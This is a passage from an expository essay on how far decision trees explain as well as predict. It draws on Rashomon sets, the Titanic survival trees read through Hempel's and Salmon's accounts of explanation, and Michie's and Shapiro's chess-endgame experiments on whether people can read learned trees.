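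In other cases the trees make different predictions for the same people. For the invented lender, the credit tree is 75% accurate and the race tree is 73% accurate, but they make opposite predictions for the 40 of the 200 applicants who are either black with good credit or white with weak credit.

In an experiment in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), TreeFARMS produced more than two million trees, and about 52% of the people in the data received conflicting predictions from them. A person is counted even if only one tree disagrees with all the others, so the 52% may include many people on whom nearly all the trees agree. Adding trees can raise this share but never lower it. A more useful figure would be the share of people for whom a substantial minority of the trees disagree with the rest.

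*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the predictions of equally well-fitting models differ most for people near the boundary between two outcomes, and that this disproportionately affects members of minority groups.

Xin and colleagues calculated how much each tree in a set relies on each feature, then took each feature's minimum and maximum across the set. If the minimum is high, every good tree relies heavily on that feature. If only the maximum is high, some good trees rely on it heavily, while others rely on it little or not at all.

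One of their datasets records whether drivers would accept a coupon for a bar. Two features about how often a driver already goes to bars had by far the highest minimum and maximum, so every good tree depended on them. In the rearrest data, features about prior offences had high maximums, so they were very important to some of the trees, but not necessarily to all. The way the data were prepared may partly explain this. Prior offences were split into four features (none, one, two or three, and more than three), so a tree can often replace one with a combination of others.

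Arslan and colleagues tested how many trees an analyst needs to rank features reliably. They resampled each of 29 datasets 20 times and used the ranking from the best 10,000 trees as the reference. The five most important features according to the single best tree closely matched the reference on 19 datasets, and those from the best 100 trees did so on 26. The order of all the features was harder to recover. It closely matched the reference on 5 datasets with one tree and on 17 with 100. An analyst can therefore often use a single tree to find the few most important features fairly well, but not to compare the rest reliably.

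### Does the set weaken the explanation or improve it?

Some researchers see these sets mainly as a problem for anyone who uses a single tree to justify a decision. If the invented lender used the race tree, it would refuse a black applicant with good credit whom the credit tree would approve. Black, Raghavan and Solon (2022) call this a "crisis of justifiability". The path through the tree correctly explains how the model reached its prediction, but not why the lender used that model instead of another about as accurate. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) adds that chance variation in the training data or the learning procedure can also make a prediction arbitrary.

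Xin and colleagues are more optimistic. They want users to choose from the whole set, for example by picking a tree that better matches what experts know. They also think the set gives a better sense of how important a feature is to the data, rather than just to one model. The coupon data support them, because a feature that every good tree relies on is unlikely to have been chosen just because of a near-tie.

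A decision-maker can also look for an action that works whichever tree is right. Bonasera and Pisinger (2026), in *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization*, consider a restaurant that must order supplies before it knows demand. Different good trees place the same day in different leaves, so they predict different demand. Their method chooses an order that meets the restaurant's targets under as large a set of good trees as possible. On real demand data, the method reduced the average cost in the worst 10% of cases by 8.3% compared with relying on the best tree, with no significant change in the overall average.

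For Boston, the whole set would probably help less. In the invented example, each of the four good trees uses race, credit or both, but neither feature appears in all four. The set shows that the two features can partly replace each other, but it can't show which of them the lender considered.

These sets also usually rank trees by their mistakes, as Varian did. A split on race that separates a group with a 45% refusal rate from one with a 10% rate adds a leaf but corrects no mistakes, so an analyst could list every good tree for the Boston data and still underestimate the role of race. A score based on probabilities would avoid this. SORTeD can rank regression trees by squared error, so an analyst could use it with refusals coded as 1 and approvals as 0. In the invented data, splitting the applicants with good credit by race lowers the total squared error from 36.2 to 34.3 but leaves the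 number of mistakes at 50.

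## Does the Titanic tree explain who survived?

The Boston records don't include the lenders' reasons, so nobody can compare the mortgage tree with those reasons. The Titanic tree is easier to check because two official inquiries took evidence on the sinking in 1912, and we can compare the tree's splits with what the witnesses described. The British inquiry heard over 100 witnesses and the US Senate inquiry heard 82, according to *Visualising the Titanic disaster* (Friendly, Symanzik and Onder, 2019).

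In Varian's four-leaf tree, one leaf contains the 276 first-class passengers aged 16 or over, of whom 174 survived. The path to that leaf explains why the tree predicts survival for them. But it isn't clear that being an adult in first class explains why those 174 people lived, because the same description fits the 102 who died.

### Hempel's account: what was to be expected

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that we explain an event by showing that it was to be expected. In his inductive-statistical account, facts about the case and a statistical law together explain an event by making it highly probable. In one of his examples, the explanation for John Jones's quick recovery from a streptococcus infection is that he took penicillin and that almost everyone who takes it for such an infection recovers quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*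 points out that if fewer than half of patients recovered, the account would offer no such explanation even if Jones got better.

The first-class leaf gives a survival rate of 63%, which is hardly high enough to make survival expected. If we generously accept any rate above 50%, the leaf explains the 174 survivals but none of the 102 deaths. Across the whole tree, this standard makes explaining a passenger's fate the same as predicting it correctly, so the tree explains what happened to the 723 passengers it classifies correctly and to none of the 323 it gets wrong.

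Hempel also required explanations to use all the relevant evidence, and the passenger list includes each person's sex. Big Think gives survival rates of 97% for first-class women and 33% for first-class men, so the leaf's 63% is misleading for both. Once we include sex, we would strongly expect a first-class woman to survive, but a first-class man's survival was improbable, so Hempel's account cannot explain it.

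The generalisation also has to be a law, not just happen to be true. In Hempel's example, all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald, but that can't explain why any one of them is bald. A survival rate from one ship on one night looks more like the school board example than the penicillin case, unless the same pattern holds on other ships.

### Salmon's account: what makes a difference

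Wesley Salmon thought high probability was the wrong test of an explanation. In *Statistical Explanation* (1971), he imagines someone who credits vitamin C when a man's cold is gone in seven days, because nearly everyone who takes it recovers that fast. The premises are true and the recovery was highly probable, but most colds are gone by then anyway. Similarly, a man who takes his wife's birth control pills will certainly avoid pregnancy, but the pills don't explain why.

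In Dawson's table, 92% of the adult men in second class died. If the death rate were also 92% among the second-class men who owned an umbrella, owning one would have nothing to do with their deaths, even though the rate is high.

Salmon's alternative asks whether a fact changes the probability. If *P*(*S*) is the chance of survival in the whole population and *P*(*S* | *C*) is the chance among people with feature *C*, then *C* is statistically relevant when the two differ. An explanation then has three steps:

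1. Start with a population and give the overall probability of the event.
2. Use relevant factors to divide the population into groups, until no further factor changes the probability inside any of them. Salmon calls such a group homogeneous.
3. Give the probability for each group, and identify the group that the person belongs to.

This almost describes a decision tree. The top of the tree contains the whole population, the splits are the relevant factors, the leaves are the groups, and the path identifies the person's group. A tree learner that works properly also wouldn't split on the umbrella, because doing so doesn't lower the impurity.

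In Salmon's account, the final probability can be low. For a group of first-class men with a 33% survival rate, the same facts can explain one man's survival as well as another's death. If the group really is homogeneous, no further fact made one man's survival more likely than another's, though this may not satisfy someone who wants to know why one man lived and the man next to him died.

Varian's four-leaf tree doesn't get that far, because sex still matters inside most of its leaves. Dawson's table doesn't have exact ages, but it allows a close comparison:

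| Leaf | Women and girls who survived | Men and boys who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Third class | 90 of 196 (46%) | 88 of 510 (17%) |
| Children, first and second class | 14 of 14 (100%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Adults, second class | 80 of 93 (86%) | 14 of 168 (8%) |
| Adults, first class | 140 of 144 (97%) | 57 of 175 (33%) |

Only the children's leaf passes. The leaf for second-class adults is the worst, because it combines a group in which most people survived with one in which almost everyone died.

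The seven-leaf tree splits on sex first and does much better. But it has a single leaf for women and girls in first and second class, whose survival rates in Dawson's table were 97% in first class and 88% in second.

Growing a larger tree wouldn't necessarily help. If every passenger had a separate leaf, no leaf could be split further, but Salmon's account requires probabilities, and one person's fate is too little data to estimate a probability reliably. A good learning algorithm stops when the data can't support another split, which may be long before it has used every relevant factor. It also can't use a factor that nobody recorded.

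### Why Salmon turned to causes

Unlike explanation, statistical relevance works in both directions. Women and girls were 21% of the people aboard the Titanic, but 48% of the survivors and 8% of the dead. Survival is therefore statistically relevant to sex, and an analyst could grow a tree that predicts sex from survival, but that tree wouldn't explain why anyone aboard was male or female.

A common cause creates a different problem. Falling air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm, so the barometer predicts the storm without causing it. Salmon could handle this example, because the barometer reading makes no further difference to the chance of a storm once we know the air pressure, but this works only if somebody measured the pressure. Different causes can also produce the same probabilities. The clinic's patients, for example, might miss appointments because they forget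 them or because the appointments are routine.

In *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), Salmon treated statistical relevance as only the first stage of an explanation. The second stage is to describe the causal processes that produce the statistics. For the Titanic, this means finding out how being a woman or travelling first class helped someone get off the ship.

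### What happened at the lifeboats

The Titanic took two hours and forty minutes to sink. It had 20 lifeboats with places for 1,178 people, just over half of those aboard. The sea was about 2°C, and Frey, Savage and Torgler (2009) note in *Surviving the Titanic Disaster* that only a handful of people were rescued from the water. Explaining who survived therefore mostly means explaining who got a place in a boat.

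Launching lifeboats partly empty made the shortage of places worse. Many passengers at first thought they were safer on the ship, and the crew launched the early boats with empty places. Friendly and colleagues point out that the last boats were only partly full too. About 710 people survived, roughly 470 fewer than the lifeboats could hold.

Some versions of the passenger list record which lifeboat each survivor used. A tree that split on this would be almost perfectly accurate and would even identify the immediate cause of survival. But it would not explain why those people were in the boats.

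There is good evidence of a cause for the split on sex. The captain ordered the officers to put women and children into the boats, and some reports describe officers firing at men who disobeyed. First Officer Murdoch oversaw loading on the starboard side and Second Officer Lightoller on the port side. By most accounts, Murdoch let men board when no more women were waiting nearby, while Lightoller took the order to mean women and children only and sent boats away with empty seats.

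A man's chances therefore depended partly on which side of the ship he went to. None of the trees can split on this, because the passenger list doesn't record where people stood. Two first-class men of the same age can be in the same leaf even if one met Murdoch and the other met Lightoller, so the leaf isn't homogeneous in Salmon's sense. Researchers need other kinds of evidence to find a cause like this. In a teaching exercise from the University of Lausanne (2020), students compare survivors' testimony to work out how the two sides applied the rule.

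The order to save women and children first made no distinction between rich and poor women, so it can't explain why the tree splits on third class. Frey and colleagues describe several other possible causes. The boats were near the first-class cabins, and most third-class passengers didn't know where the boats were or how to reach the upper decks. Passengers had not had a safety drill. People in first class also heard about the danger sooner, had more contact with senior officers and were used to giving the crew orders.

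People disagreed about these causes from the start. Lord Mersey, who chaired the British inquiry, rejected the claim that the crew had treated third-class passengers unfairly. He blamed the distance from their quarters to the boats, along with their reluctance to leave the ship and their luggage. But his inquiry called no third-class passengers as witnesses, so it had little evidence about what happened below deck. The tree's split on third class would look the same whether the crew had held passengers back, the passengers had got lost or they had waited too long.

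### Does a regression do better?

Frey and colleagues tested nine hypotheses about survival with probit regressions, which are similar to logistic ones. They collected data on all 2,207 people aboard and had ages for all but 21 of them. Their main estimates, in percentage points, were:

- Female passengers were 53 points more likely to survive than male passengers, and children were 15 points more likely than adults.
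- First-class passengers were about 38 points more likely to survive than third-class passengers, and second-class passengers about 15 points more likely. Adjusting for sex barely changed these figures.
- Among adult women, those aged 16 to 35 were 15 points more likely to survive than older women. Having a child aboard added another 16 points.
- Passengers travelling alone did about as well as those in groups.
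- People from England were about 10 points less likely to survive than other passengers.

The regressions match the seven-leaf tree where they overlap. When the researchers let the effect of class differ by sex, first-class men were 30 percentage points more likely to survive than third-class men, but second-class men were no more likely to survive than third-class men. The tree separates first-class men from other men, but groups first- and second-class women together.

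They report that the crew were 18 percentage points more likely to survive than the passengers, but this figure compares the crew only with third-class passengers, because the regression has separate terms for first and second class. In Dawson's table, 24% of the crew survived, compared with 38% of all passengers.

Their estimates for different parts of the crew are better evidence about causes. Compared with the staff of the ship's restaurant, the deck crew were 74 percentage points more likely to survive, the engine crew 39 and the stewards and kitchen staff 32. Each lifeboat needed sailors to handle it, and the officers who picked them were deck crew themselves. Varian's trees could not show these differences because his passenger list left out the crew.

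Frey, Savage and Torgler (2011), in *Behavior under Extreme Conditions*, call the sinking a "quasi-natural field experiment". The iceberg struck everyone on board at the same time, but nobody assigned passengers to classes at random. Third-class passengers differed from first-class ones in wealth, language and many other ways, as well as in where their cabins were. The regressions adjust for some of these differences, but they still measure associations, as the tree does.

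The regressions also can't distinguish between the possible causes of the class gap, because better information, nearer cabins and influence over the crew would all help first-class passengers. Frey and colleagues could measure the distance from cabin to boats for only 325 people, 64% of whom survived, compared with about a third of everyone aboard. The sample was too skewed to settle the question because most of the cabin information came from survivors.

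### Do women survive other shipwrecks?

If being a woman explains survival on the Titanic through some general law, women should also survive more often than men in other shipwrecks. A German submarine torpedoed the Lusitania in 1915, and it sank in under 20 minutes. The captains of both ships ordered women and children to be saved first, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, but women on the Lusitania survived at about the same rate as men. Frey, Savage and Torgler (2010), in *Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms*, concluded that time was crucial, since people may need time to put social norms ahead of their instincts.

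Two ships are not much evidence for this, and a larger study didn't support it. *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) covers more than 15,000 people in 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011. Women were significantly more likely than men to survive in only two of them, the Titanic and the Birkenhead. They were significantly less likely to survive in 11, and the other five showed no clear difference. How quickly a ship sank made no detectable difference to women's chances of survival relative to men's.

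In the 16 shipwrecks other than the Titanic and the Lusitania, 17.9% of women survived, compared with 34.6% of men. Crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers. Women did relatively worse on British ships, which counts against Frey and colleagues' suggestion that British passengers on the Titanic died more often because the men behaved like gentlemen.

The smallest Titanic tree, which predicts that women survive and men die, would therefore do badly on most of these ships. When the ferry Estonia sank in the Baltic in 1994, 852 of the 989 people aboard died. The survival rate was 5.4% for women and 22% for men. The tree would have been correct for roughly 42% of the people aboard, while predicting that everyone died would have been correct for 86%.

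By Hempel's standard, "women survived" seems to be only a true statement about one group of people, like "all members of the school board are bald." The cause must be something that made the Titanic unusual, and Elinder and Erixson think it was the captain. In their fullest regression, a captain's order to save women and children first raised women's survival rate relative to men's by 9.6 percentage points.

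Elinder and Erixson's evidence for this is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Without the Titanic and the Lusitania, only three captains in the data gave the order. When they tested its effect without the other hypotheses, they estimated it at 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. On one of the three ships, the Arctic, every woman and child died when it sank in 1854. An order probably helps only if the crew are willing and able to enforce it, as the Titanic's officers were.

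A decision tree can only split on things that vary in its data. The captain's order to save women and children first was the same for everyone aboard the Titanic, so no tree grown from the passenger list could have found its effect, however many passengers there were. When researchers add other ships, the order varies, and they can see that the advantage of being a woman on the Titanic may have depended on it.

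### What does a count of siblings stand for?

One split in the seven-leaf tree is harder to interpret. Among boys aged 9 or under in second and third class, it separates the 24 who had up to two siblings or spouses aboard from the 16 who had more. For boys this young, the feature counts only brothers and sisters, though for an adult it could also include a husband or wife.

The names on the passenger list show that the 16 boys came from just seven families, all in third class. Only one of the boys survived. Four were brothers called Rice, travelling with their mother and another brother, and all six died. Brothers usually lived or died together, so the leaf holds closer to seven independent cases than 16. The significance test behind the split treats the boys as unrelated, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

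The number of siblings could stand for several things:

- A mother with five children would find it harder to get them all through the corridors and up to the boats.
- A family may have refused to separate. If an officer turned away the father or an older son, the mother might have kept the younger children with her.
- The split may partly reflect class. The leaf for boys with few siblings includes the second-class boys, all of whom survived according to Dawson's table. But the learner could have split on class here and found a stronger association with siblings, so class is probably not the whole explanation.

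A split on one feature may stand for another that overlaps with it, as with race and credit in the Boston mortgage tree. Other evidence gives some support to the idea that families had trouble staying together. Elinder and Erixson found that people travelling in groups were less likely to survive across the shipwrecks they studied. Frey and colleagues found no such effect on the Titanic itself, but they compared people travelling alone with groups of every size, which treats a couple the same as a family of seven.

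### Explaining and predicting

Galit Shmueli, a statistician, argues in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that explaining and predicting are different tasks and often need different models. In explanatory modelling, researchers start from a causal theory and use data to test it. Their variables stand for ideas in the theory, such as wealth or access to information. In predictive modelling, researchers try to predict new cases correctly, and they can use any feature that is available when the prediction is made.

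By this distinction, Frey and colleagues were doing explanatory modelling, because they stated their hypotheses about wealth, biology and social norms before running the regressions. Varian was doing something closer to predictive modelling. Stating hypotheses first doesn't make the regressions right about causes, since a feature such as class can stand for too many ideas. But the researchers had to say what they thought each feature meant, and a tree can be learned without that step.

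Shmueli also shows that a model can predict better by leaving out something true. The expected error of a prediction has three parts:

Expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the part of the outcome that no model can predict. Bias is how far a model is wrong on average, and variance is how much its predictions change when it is trained on different samples. Someone who wants an explanation mostly cares about removing bias, while someone who wants predictions will accept some bias if it reduces variance by more.

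Suppose that two groups of passengers have true survival chances of 50% and 60%, and we have data on ten people from each. If we estimate the rates separately, the estimates have no bias and an average variance of 0.0245. If we combine the groups, each estimate is off by 5 percentage points on average, which adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected squared error, but the variance falls to 0.0123, for a total of 0.0148. The typical error drops from about 16 percentage points to 12, even though the combined model ignores a real difference between the groups.

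Pruning a tree may also remove splits that reflect real causes, so a feature missing from the tree may still have made a difference.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks the type of model matters less. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that when we can't understand the world through a model, the reason is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, which she calls link uncertainty. One of her examples is a neural network that identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so she thinks the network can add to their understanding even though nobody can follow its calculations. She is much more doubtful about a network said to detect people's sexual orientation from their faces, because there is little evidence that the two are linked.

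On this view, the splits in a single tree can differ in how much they help us understand. The split on sex in the seven-leaf tree has strong support, because witnesses described the order and how the officers enforced it. The split on third class has some support, but the causes are disputed. The split on siblings has hardly any support, though it is as easy to read as the other two.

Sullivan may underestimate how much it helps to see what a model uses. A skin cancer network might rely partly on the rulers that doctors often place beside suspicious moles, in which case the medical evidence about moles would not support its predictions. We have to know which features matter to the model before we can tell which links need evidence. This is easy for a tree, because anyone who reads the seven-leaf tree can see that it uses the number of siblings and ask why.

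### The case for the tree as a summary

Varian claimed only that his trees can help to summarise relationships in data and predict outcomes, not that they identify causes. The seven-leaf tree does well by that standard, because it reduces more than a thousand records to a few groups with very different survival rates. Friendly and colleagues add that trees are more intuitive to look at than the usual statistical models.

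A good summary also makes it clearer what needs explaining. The tree helps narrow the question from why third-class passengers died more often to why class made such a large difference among women, when second-class men did no better than third-class men. The officers' rule is plausibly part of the answer. If the officers turned most men away, reaching the boats early would have helped men much less than women.

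Researchers can test ideas like this with a dataset that Friendly and colleagues mention, which lists when each lifeboat left and who was in it. If third-class women died mainly because they reached the deck late, they should make up a larger share of the women in the later boats. If the two officers applied the order differently, boats from Murdoch's side should contain more male passengers than boats from Lightoller's side. The tree could have prompted the first test, but the second had to come from the witnesses, because the passenger list doesn't distinguish between the two sides of the ship.

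## Whether people can follow a correct tree: chess endgames and later experiments

The seven-leaf Titanic tree is easy to read, and the doubts about it concern what happened on the ship. In a chess endgame with only a few pieces left, a computer can work out the true result of every position, and nothing outside the board affects that result. A decision tree for such an endgame can therefore be right about every position. But around 1980, researchers who grew such trees found that a chess master couldn't make sense of them.

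### Rook against knight

In 1978 Donald Michie, who ran an artificial intelligence laboratory in Edinburgh, gave a class at Stanford a hard programming exercise. One side has a king and rook, the other has a king and knight, and the knight's side is to move. The program has to recognise whether the knight's side is lost in two ply (one move by each side), meaning that whatever move it makes, the rook's side can reply by capturing the knight or giving checkmate. Michie (1982) called such patterns straightforward for chess masters to recognise but effectively impossible to program.

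Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, recalls that Quinlan tried the exercise himself while visiting Stanford. His algorithm, ID3, grows a tree from a small working set of positions and tests it on others. It adds the positions the tree gets wrong to the working set, discards the tree and grows a new one. On a hard problem it may repeat this 19 or 20 times.

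In one of the easier versions, Quinlan used seven features, four with three possible values and three with two. These allow 3<sup>4</sup> × 2<sup>3</sup> = 648 combinations, and the data contained 647 of them. The tree therefore summarized a nearly complete list and had almost nothing new to predict.

A harder problem is to decide whether the knight's side is lost in three ply, meaning that the rook's side is to move and has a move that leaves the knight's side lost in the way just described. Masters took up to half a minute over such positions and occasionally got them wrong. Quinlan chose 49 features, and ID3 used 715 training positions to grow a correct tree with 177 nodes, including leaves. Growing the tree took 34 seconds of computer time, not counting the human work of choosing features. The tree ran five times faster than the best search program Quinlan could write for the same task,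 which had taken him months.

When the researchers showed the tree to a chess master, he couldn't make sense of any part of it. Michie calls this "a total blackout". He says that his laboratory saw the same thing with other chess trees, and that industrial colleagues saw it in circuit-board testing and process control.

This is an anecdote about one expert, and Michie describes no test of what the master could do. Given a position and its 49 feature values, the master could presumably have followed the path to a leaf. But he seems to have had no explanation of why the values along that path should mean that the knight was lost.

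Rules written by a person can also be hard to follow. *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) mentions a table of 48 rules that Don Beal wrote in 1977 for the chess endgame of king and pawn against king. The table was correct, compact and very fast, but people who inspected it found it completely opaque.

Shapiro also gives an industrial example of the problems opacity can cause. In 1975, productivity fell sharply at a Dutch steel mill with a new automatic control system. An 18-month study found that the operators didn't fully understand how the programs controlled the mill, so they stood back and intervened late. The mill became less productive than plants with traditional controls. The study recommended displays that would help operators predict the system's behavior and understand its decisions.

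### The human window

A program can solve an endgame by memory or by calculation. In *Human Window on the World*, Michie (1985) describes an extreme case of solving by memory, a program for queen against rook that Kenneth Thompson presented in 1977. Thompson had a computer work backwards through all four million positions and store the right move for each in a table. A search program stores much less but has to examine many continuations. For one part of the king-and-pawn endgame, Shapiro estimates that a simple search would look nine ply ahead and examine up to 30,000 positions.

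A person can't memorise four million moves or work through 30,000 positions. Michie's "human window" is the range between these extremes, where a method needs little enough memory and calculation for a person to use it. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* also connects the idea with the trade-off between time and storage in chess endgames.

Quinlan's tree shows that memory and calculation aren't the whole problem. It has only 177 nodes, and classifying a position means following one path. In both memory and calculation, it is far closer to what a person can manage than Thompson's table, yet the chess master still couldn't understand it.

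Shapiro, who wrote his doctoral thesis in Michie's laboratory, therefore set two conditions for what he called a brain-compatible description. A person must be able to understand it and to check it mentally on any example. The second condition is close to Lipton's simulatability. The first is stricter, because someone can carry out a procedure correctly without understanding it.

### Splitting the problem into named parts

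Shapiro's main test was a harder endgame. White, who moves first, has a king and a pawn, and Black has a king and a rook. The pawn is on a7, one step from becoming a queen. Of the 209,718 legal positions, White wins 129,825 (62%). None of the chess books Shapiro consulted covered this endgame, and the masters he asked thought nobody could write a complete set of rules for it.

His method, structured induction, combines a human plan with learned trees:

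1. An expert lists the features that matter most for the whole problem.
2. If a feature is too complicated to program directly, it becomes a sub-problem with its own list of features. The expert repeats this until a programmer can code everything on the lists.
3. Starting with the lowest sub-problems, the expert supplies examples and ID3 learns a small tree from them. The expert tries the tree on new positions and adds examples or corrects features where it fails.
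4. Each finished tree gets a meaningful name and then serves as a single feature in the tree above it.

White has a pawn that is about to become a queen, so White fails to win only if something delays the promotion long enough for Black to exploit it. One of the trees is a chain of questions about such delays:

| Is there a good delay because of... | Positions where the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| a threat of checkmate? | 821 |
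| the white king standing on the promotion square? | 3,152 |
| a check to the white king? | 32,698 |
| a double attack on the king and the new queen? | 6,962 |
| a hidden check? | 30 |
| None of these, so no delay | 144,664 |

Each of the first four questions has its own small tree. The complete solution has nine trees on four levels, with 108 nodes in all. Shapiro limited each tree to at most seven features, and when the code for one feature grew to 55 lines, he turned that feature into a sub-problem too.

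The program can also print the reasons for its answers. In one position, the white king is on g8, the pawn on a7, the black king on c7 and the black rook on d4. If the pawn becomes a queen, the rook can attack both the queen and the white king from d8, where the black king protects it. The program answers 12 basic questions about this position. A shortened explanation keeps four of the answers, including that the black king controls the key square. Its conclusion is that a double attack delays White, so White doesn't win. Danny Kopec, an American national master who supplied examples for the project, preferred this short version to two longer ones.

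Shapiro and his colleagues developed the rules without access to the true results, and later checked each saved version against a database of every position:

| Version | Examples supplied so far | Positions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1,918 |
| 2 | 181 | 227 |
| 3 | 261 | 69 |
| 4 | 364 | 15 |

The first version took about four weeks of work, and the other three took six weeks in total. Once the database had identified the last 15 errors, the printed explanations helped Shapiro correct them all in under two hours. He says that errors of similar subtlety had earlier taken about 20 times as long. This is better evidence of readability than an expert's opinion, because someone had to understand the rules well enough to repair them. But having the complete list of errors must also have helped.

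### What made Shapiro's trees readable?

The readable solution's nine small trees had 108 nodes in total. Shapiro grew 50 single trees for the same endgame, all completely correct, which averaged 95.6 nodes and took about 15% less computation to run. These trees used the same basic features as the readable solution, so meaningful features weren't enough to make a tree readable. The single trees lacked intermediate ideas, such as "a delay because of a double attack".

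The shape of the trees probably helped too. A chain has the same one-sided form as the CORELS rule list for rearrest. Halfway down the chain of delays, a reader only has to remember that none of the earlier delays applied, rather than the particular combination of answers they would need to remember in a tree that branches on both sides.

Shapiro concluded that people can process a tree if it is a chain of no more than about seven tests. His evidence for the number seven is weak, because he imposed that limit on the pawn-against-rook trees from the start. He never compared chains of seven tests with otherwise similar chains of ten.

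His first experiment, on king and pawn against king, comes closest to such a comparison. Two of its six trees are chains of eight and ten questions, and he found this set of trees harder to understand. But he blames the features for this. When a tree misclassified a position, the researchers had often altered a feature to fix that one failure, until the features became cumbersome and hard to follow. Because the longer chains and the worse features occurred together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

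It does show how much complexity a few exceptions can add. One tree, for deciding whether the pawn can run safely to promotion, has 17 nodes. Without two features for special cases, it has 13 nodes and is still correct for 99.998% of the 83,622 positions, or all but roughly two. Shapiro suggests that for harder problems it may be better to accept a few errors and keep the rules within the human window.

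He also judged readability largely by his own opinion and that of the chess experts. The experts had chosen many of the questions in the structured trees, so the trees matched how they thought about the game. Another master might have divided the problem differently and found these trees less clear. Michie's laboratory also had a reason to emphasise the problem, because it was developing a language for structured induction, and a version was on sale as RuleMaster.

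### How much of the explanation did the algorithm learn?

Most of the structured solution's accuracy came from the human plan. With the plan, ID3 needed only 61 examples to learn all nine trees. When Shapiro gave it the same 61 examples and all the basic features without the plan, it produced 66 single trees that classified an average of 72.1% of positions correctly. Always predicting a white win would be correct for about 62% of positions.

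He also measured the difference in bits. If a share *p* of positions are wins, the uncertainty about the result of one position is:

−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.619, this is 0.959 bits. A correct rule removes all of it. The 66 single trees removed an average of 0.151 bits, so Shapiro attributes the other 0.808 bits (84%) to the plan. He notes that this may overstate the plan's contribution, because without the plan ID3 had to choose among 36 features at once and may be worse at that. More data could also make up for the missing plan, since about 175 examples were enough for a correct single tree.

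When a reader learns from these trees that a double attack delays the promotion, the explanation comes mostly from the people who named the double attack and decided that delays mattered. ID3 learned how to combine their features, which was still useful because the experts couldn't have stated the full rules themselves.

Learned rules can be readable without such a plan when the problem is simpler. Michie describes a 1970s project in which Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen learned rules for 19 soybean diseases from 307 diagnosed cases with 35 features each. The learned rules were more than 99% accurate on 376 new cases, compared with 83% for rules that Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, had helped to write. Jacobsen improved his rules to 93%, then gave them up and adopted the learned ones as reference material. Shapiro says experts could understand the learned rules and check them mentally.

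Michie also reports that structured induction worked outside chess. WILLARD forecasts severe thunderstorms using 30 small modules that are four levels deep on average. EARL diagnoses faults in electrical transformers. In all 30 test cases, EARL agreed with the expert whose judgments it was based on, but 30 cases can't rule out a disagreement rate of up to about 10%. Matching his decisions also doesn't show that other people could follow EARL's reasons.

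A readable tree can also reach the right answer for a reason that a person wouldn't give. Shapiro's features included one for checkmate, but the program didn't use it to classify two positions in which White was checkmated. The reason it gave for one was that the white king was on the promotion square, and for the other that the king was in check. Both reasons were true and both classifications were correct. The experts weren't bothered at first, because checkmate is so rare in this endgame that they don't immediately look for it. Shapiro thought it mattered, since a printed explanation is useful only if the position is classified for the right reason.

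### How quickly a tree outgrows its reader

If every split in a tree has two branches, the tree has one more leaf than splits, so 177 nodes would mean 88 splits and 89 leaves. Michie counts 84 tests in Quinlan's tree, which fits 177 nodes if a few of the splits had three branches.

The longest path could be much shorter than this. Seven levels of yes-or-no questions can lead to 128 leaves, so a tree with 89 leaves could in principle classify every position with seven questions or fewer. But a reader who wants to understand the whole tree has to go through every path:

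| Shape of tree | Longest path | Leaves | Answers to read if every path is written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of seven questions | 7 | 8 | 35 |
| Three full levels | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| Seven full levels | 7 | 128 | 896 |

The chain and the tree with seven full levels have equally long paths, but the full tree takes about 25 times as much reading. So limiting depth alone does little to limit size. The greedy trees in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, with a maximum depth of six, can contain up to 63 splits, nine times Shapiro's limit for a single tree.

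The table also shows that counting answers doesn't measure difficulty very well. The chain has more answers to read than the tree with three full levels, although both have eight leaves. A reader may still find the chain easier, because each path adds one "yes" to a series of "no" answers.

Prior knowledge also affects how much a reader can hold in mind. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in Chess Memory*, tested chess players ranging from strong amateurs to grandmasters. They showed the players up to five positions for five seconds each and asked them to recall the pieces. The theory they were testing applies the limit of about seven items to chunks, which are familiar patterns that a person remembers as one item. Recall got worse with more boards, but the expert players still remembered more pieces than the original version of the theory predicted.

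A master may see "double attack" as a single chunk, while a beginner may have to treat it as four or five separate facts about where the pieces stand. A chain of seven named questions could therefore be easy for one reader and far too much for another, and no fixed number of splits makes a tree unreadable for everyone.

### Experiments with more readers

Later researchers measured how well larger groups of people did on set tasks. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues asked 51 business students to classify cases using decision tables, binary trees, if-then rules and oblique rules, and to answer questions about these models. The conditions in oblique rules combine several features in a weighted sum.

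The students were most accurate, fastest and most confident with the tables, and most found tables the easiest to use. With every format, larger models made their answers slower, less accurate and less confident. A table and a tree can contain the same rules, so some of the difficulty of reading a tree comes from its layout. Readers can look up a combination of values directly in a table, whereas they have to trace a path through a tree. This advantage probably disappears as the model grows, because a full table for ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 entries.

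Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?*, looked only at trees. They asked 69 people 98 questions about trees with different numbers of leaves, depths, branches per split and layouts. The depth of the deepest leaf a person had to reach to answer the question, a property researchers usually overlook, mattered most.

So the same large tree can be easy for a refused borrower, whose own path may be short, and hard for an auditor, who also has to look at the deepest leaves. The result also fits Shapiro's practice of keeping each tree shallow, though his readers still have to move between levels to explain a position fully.

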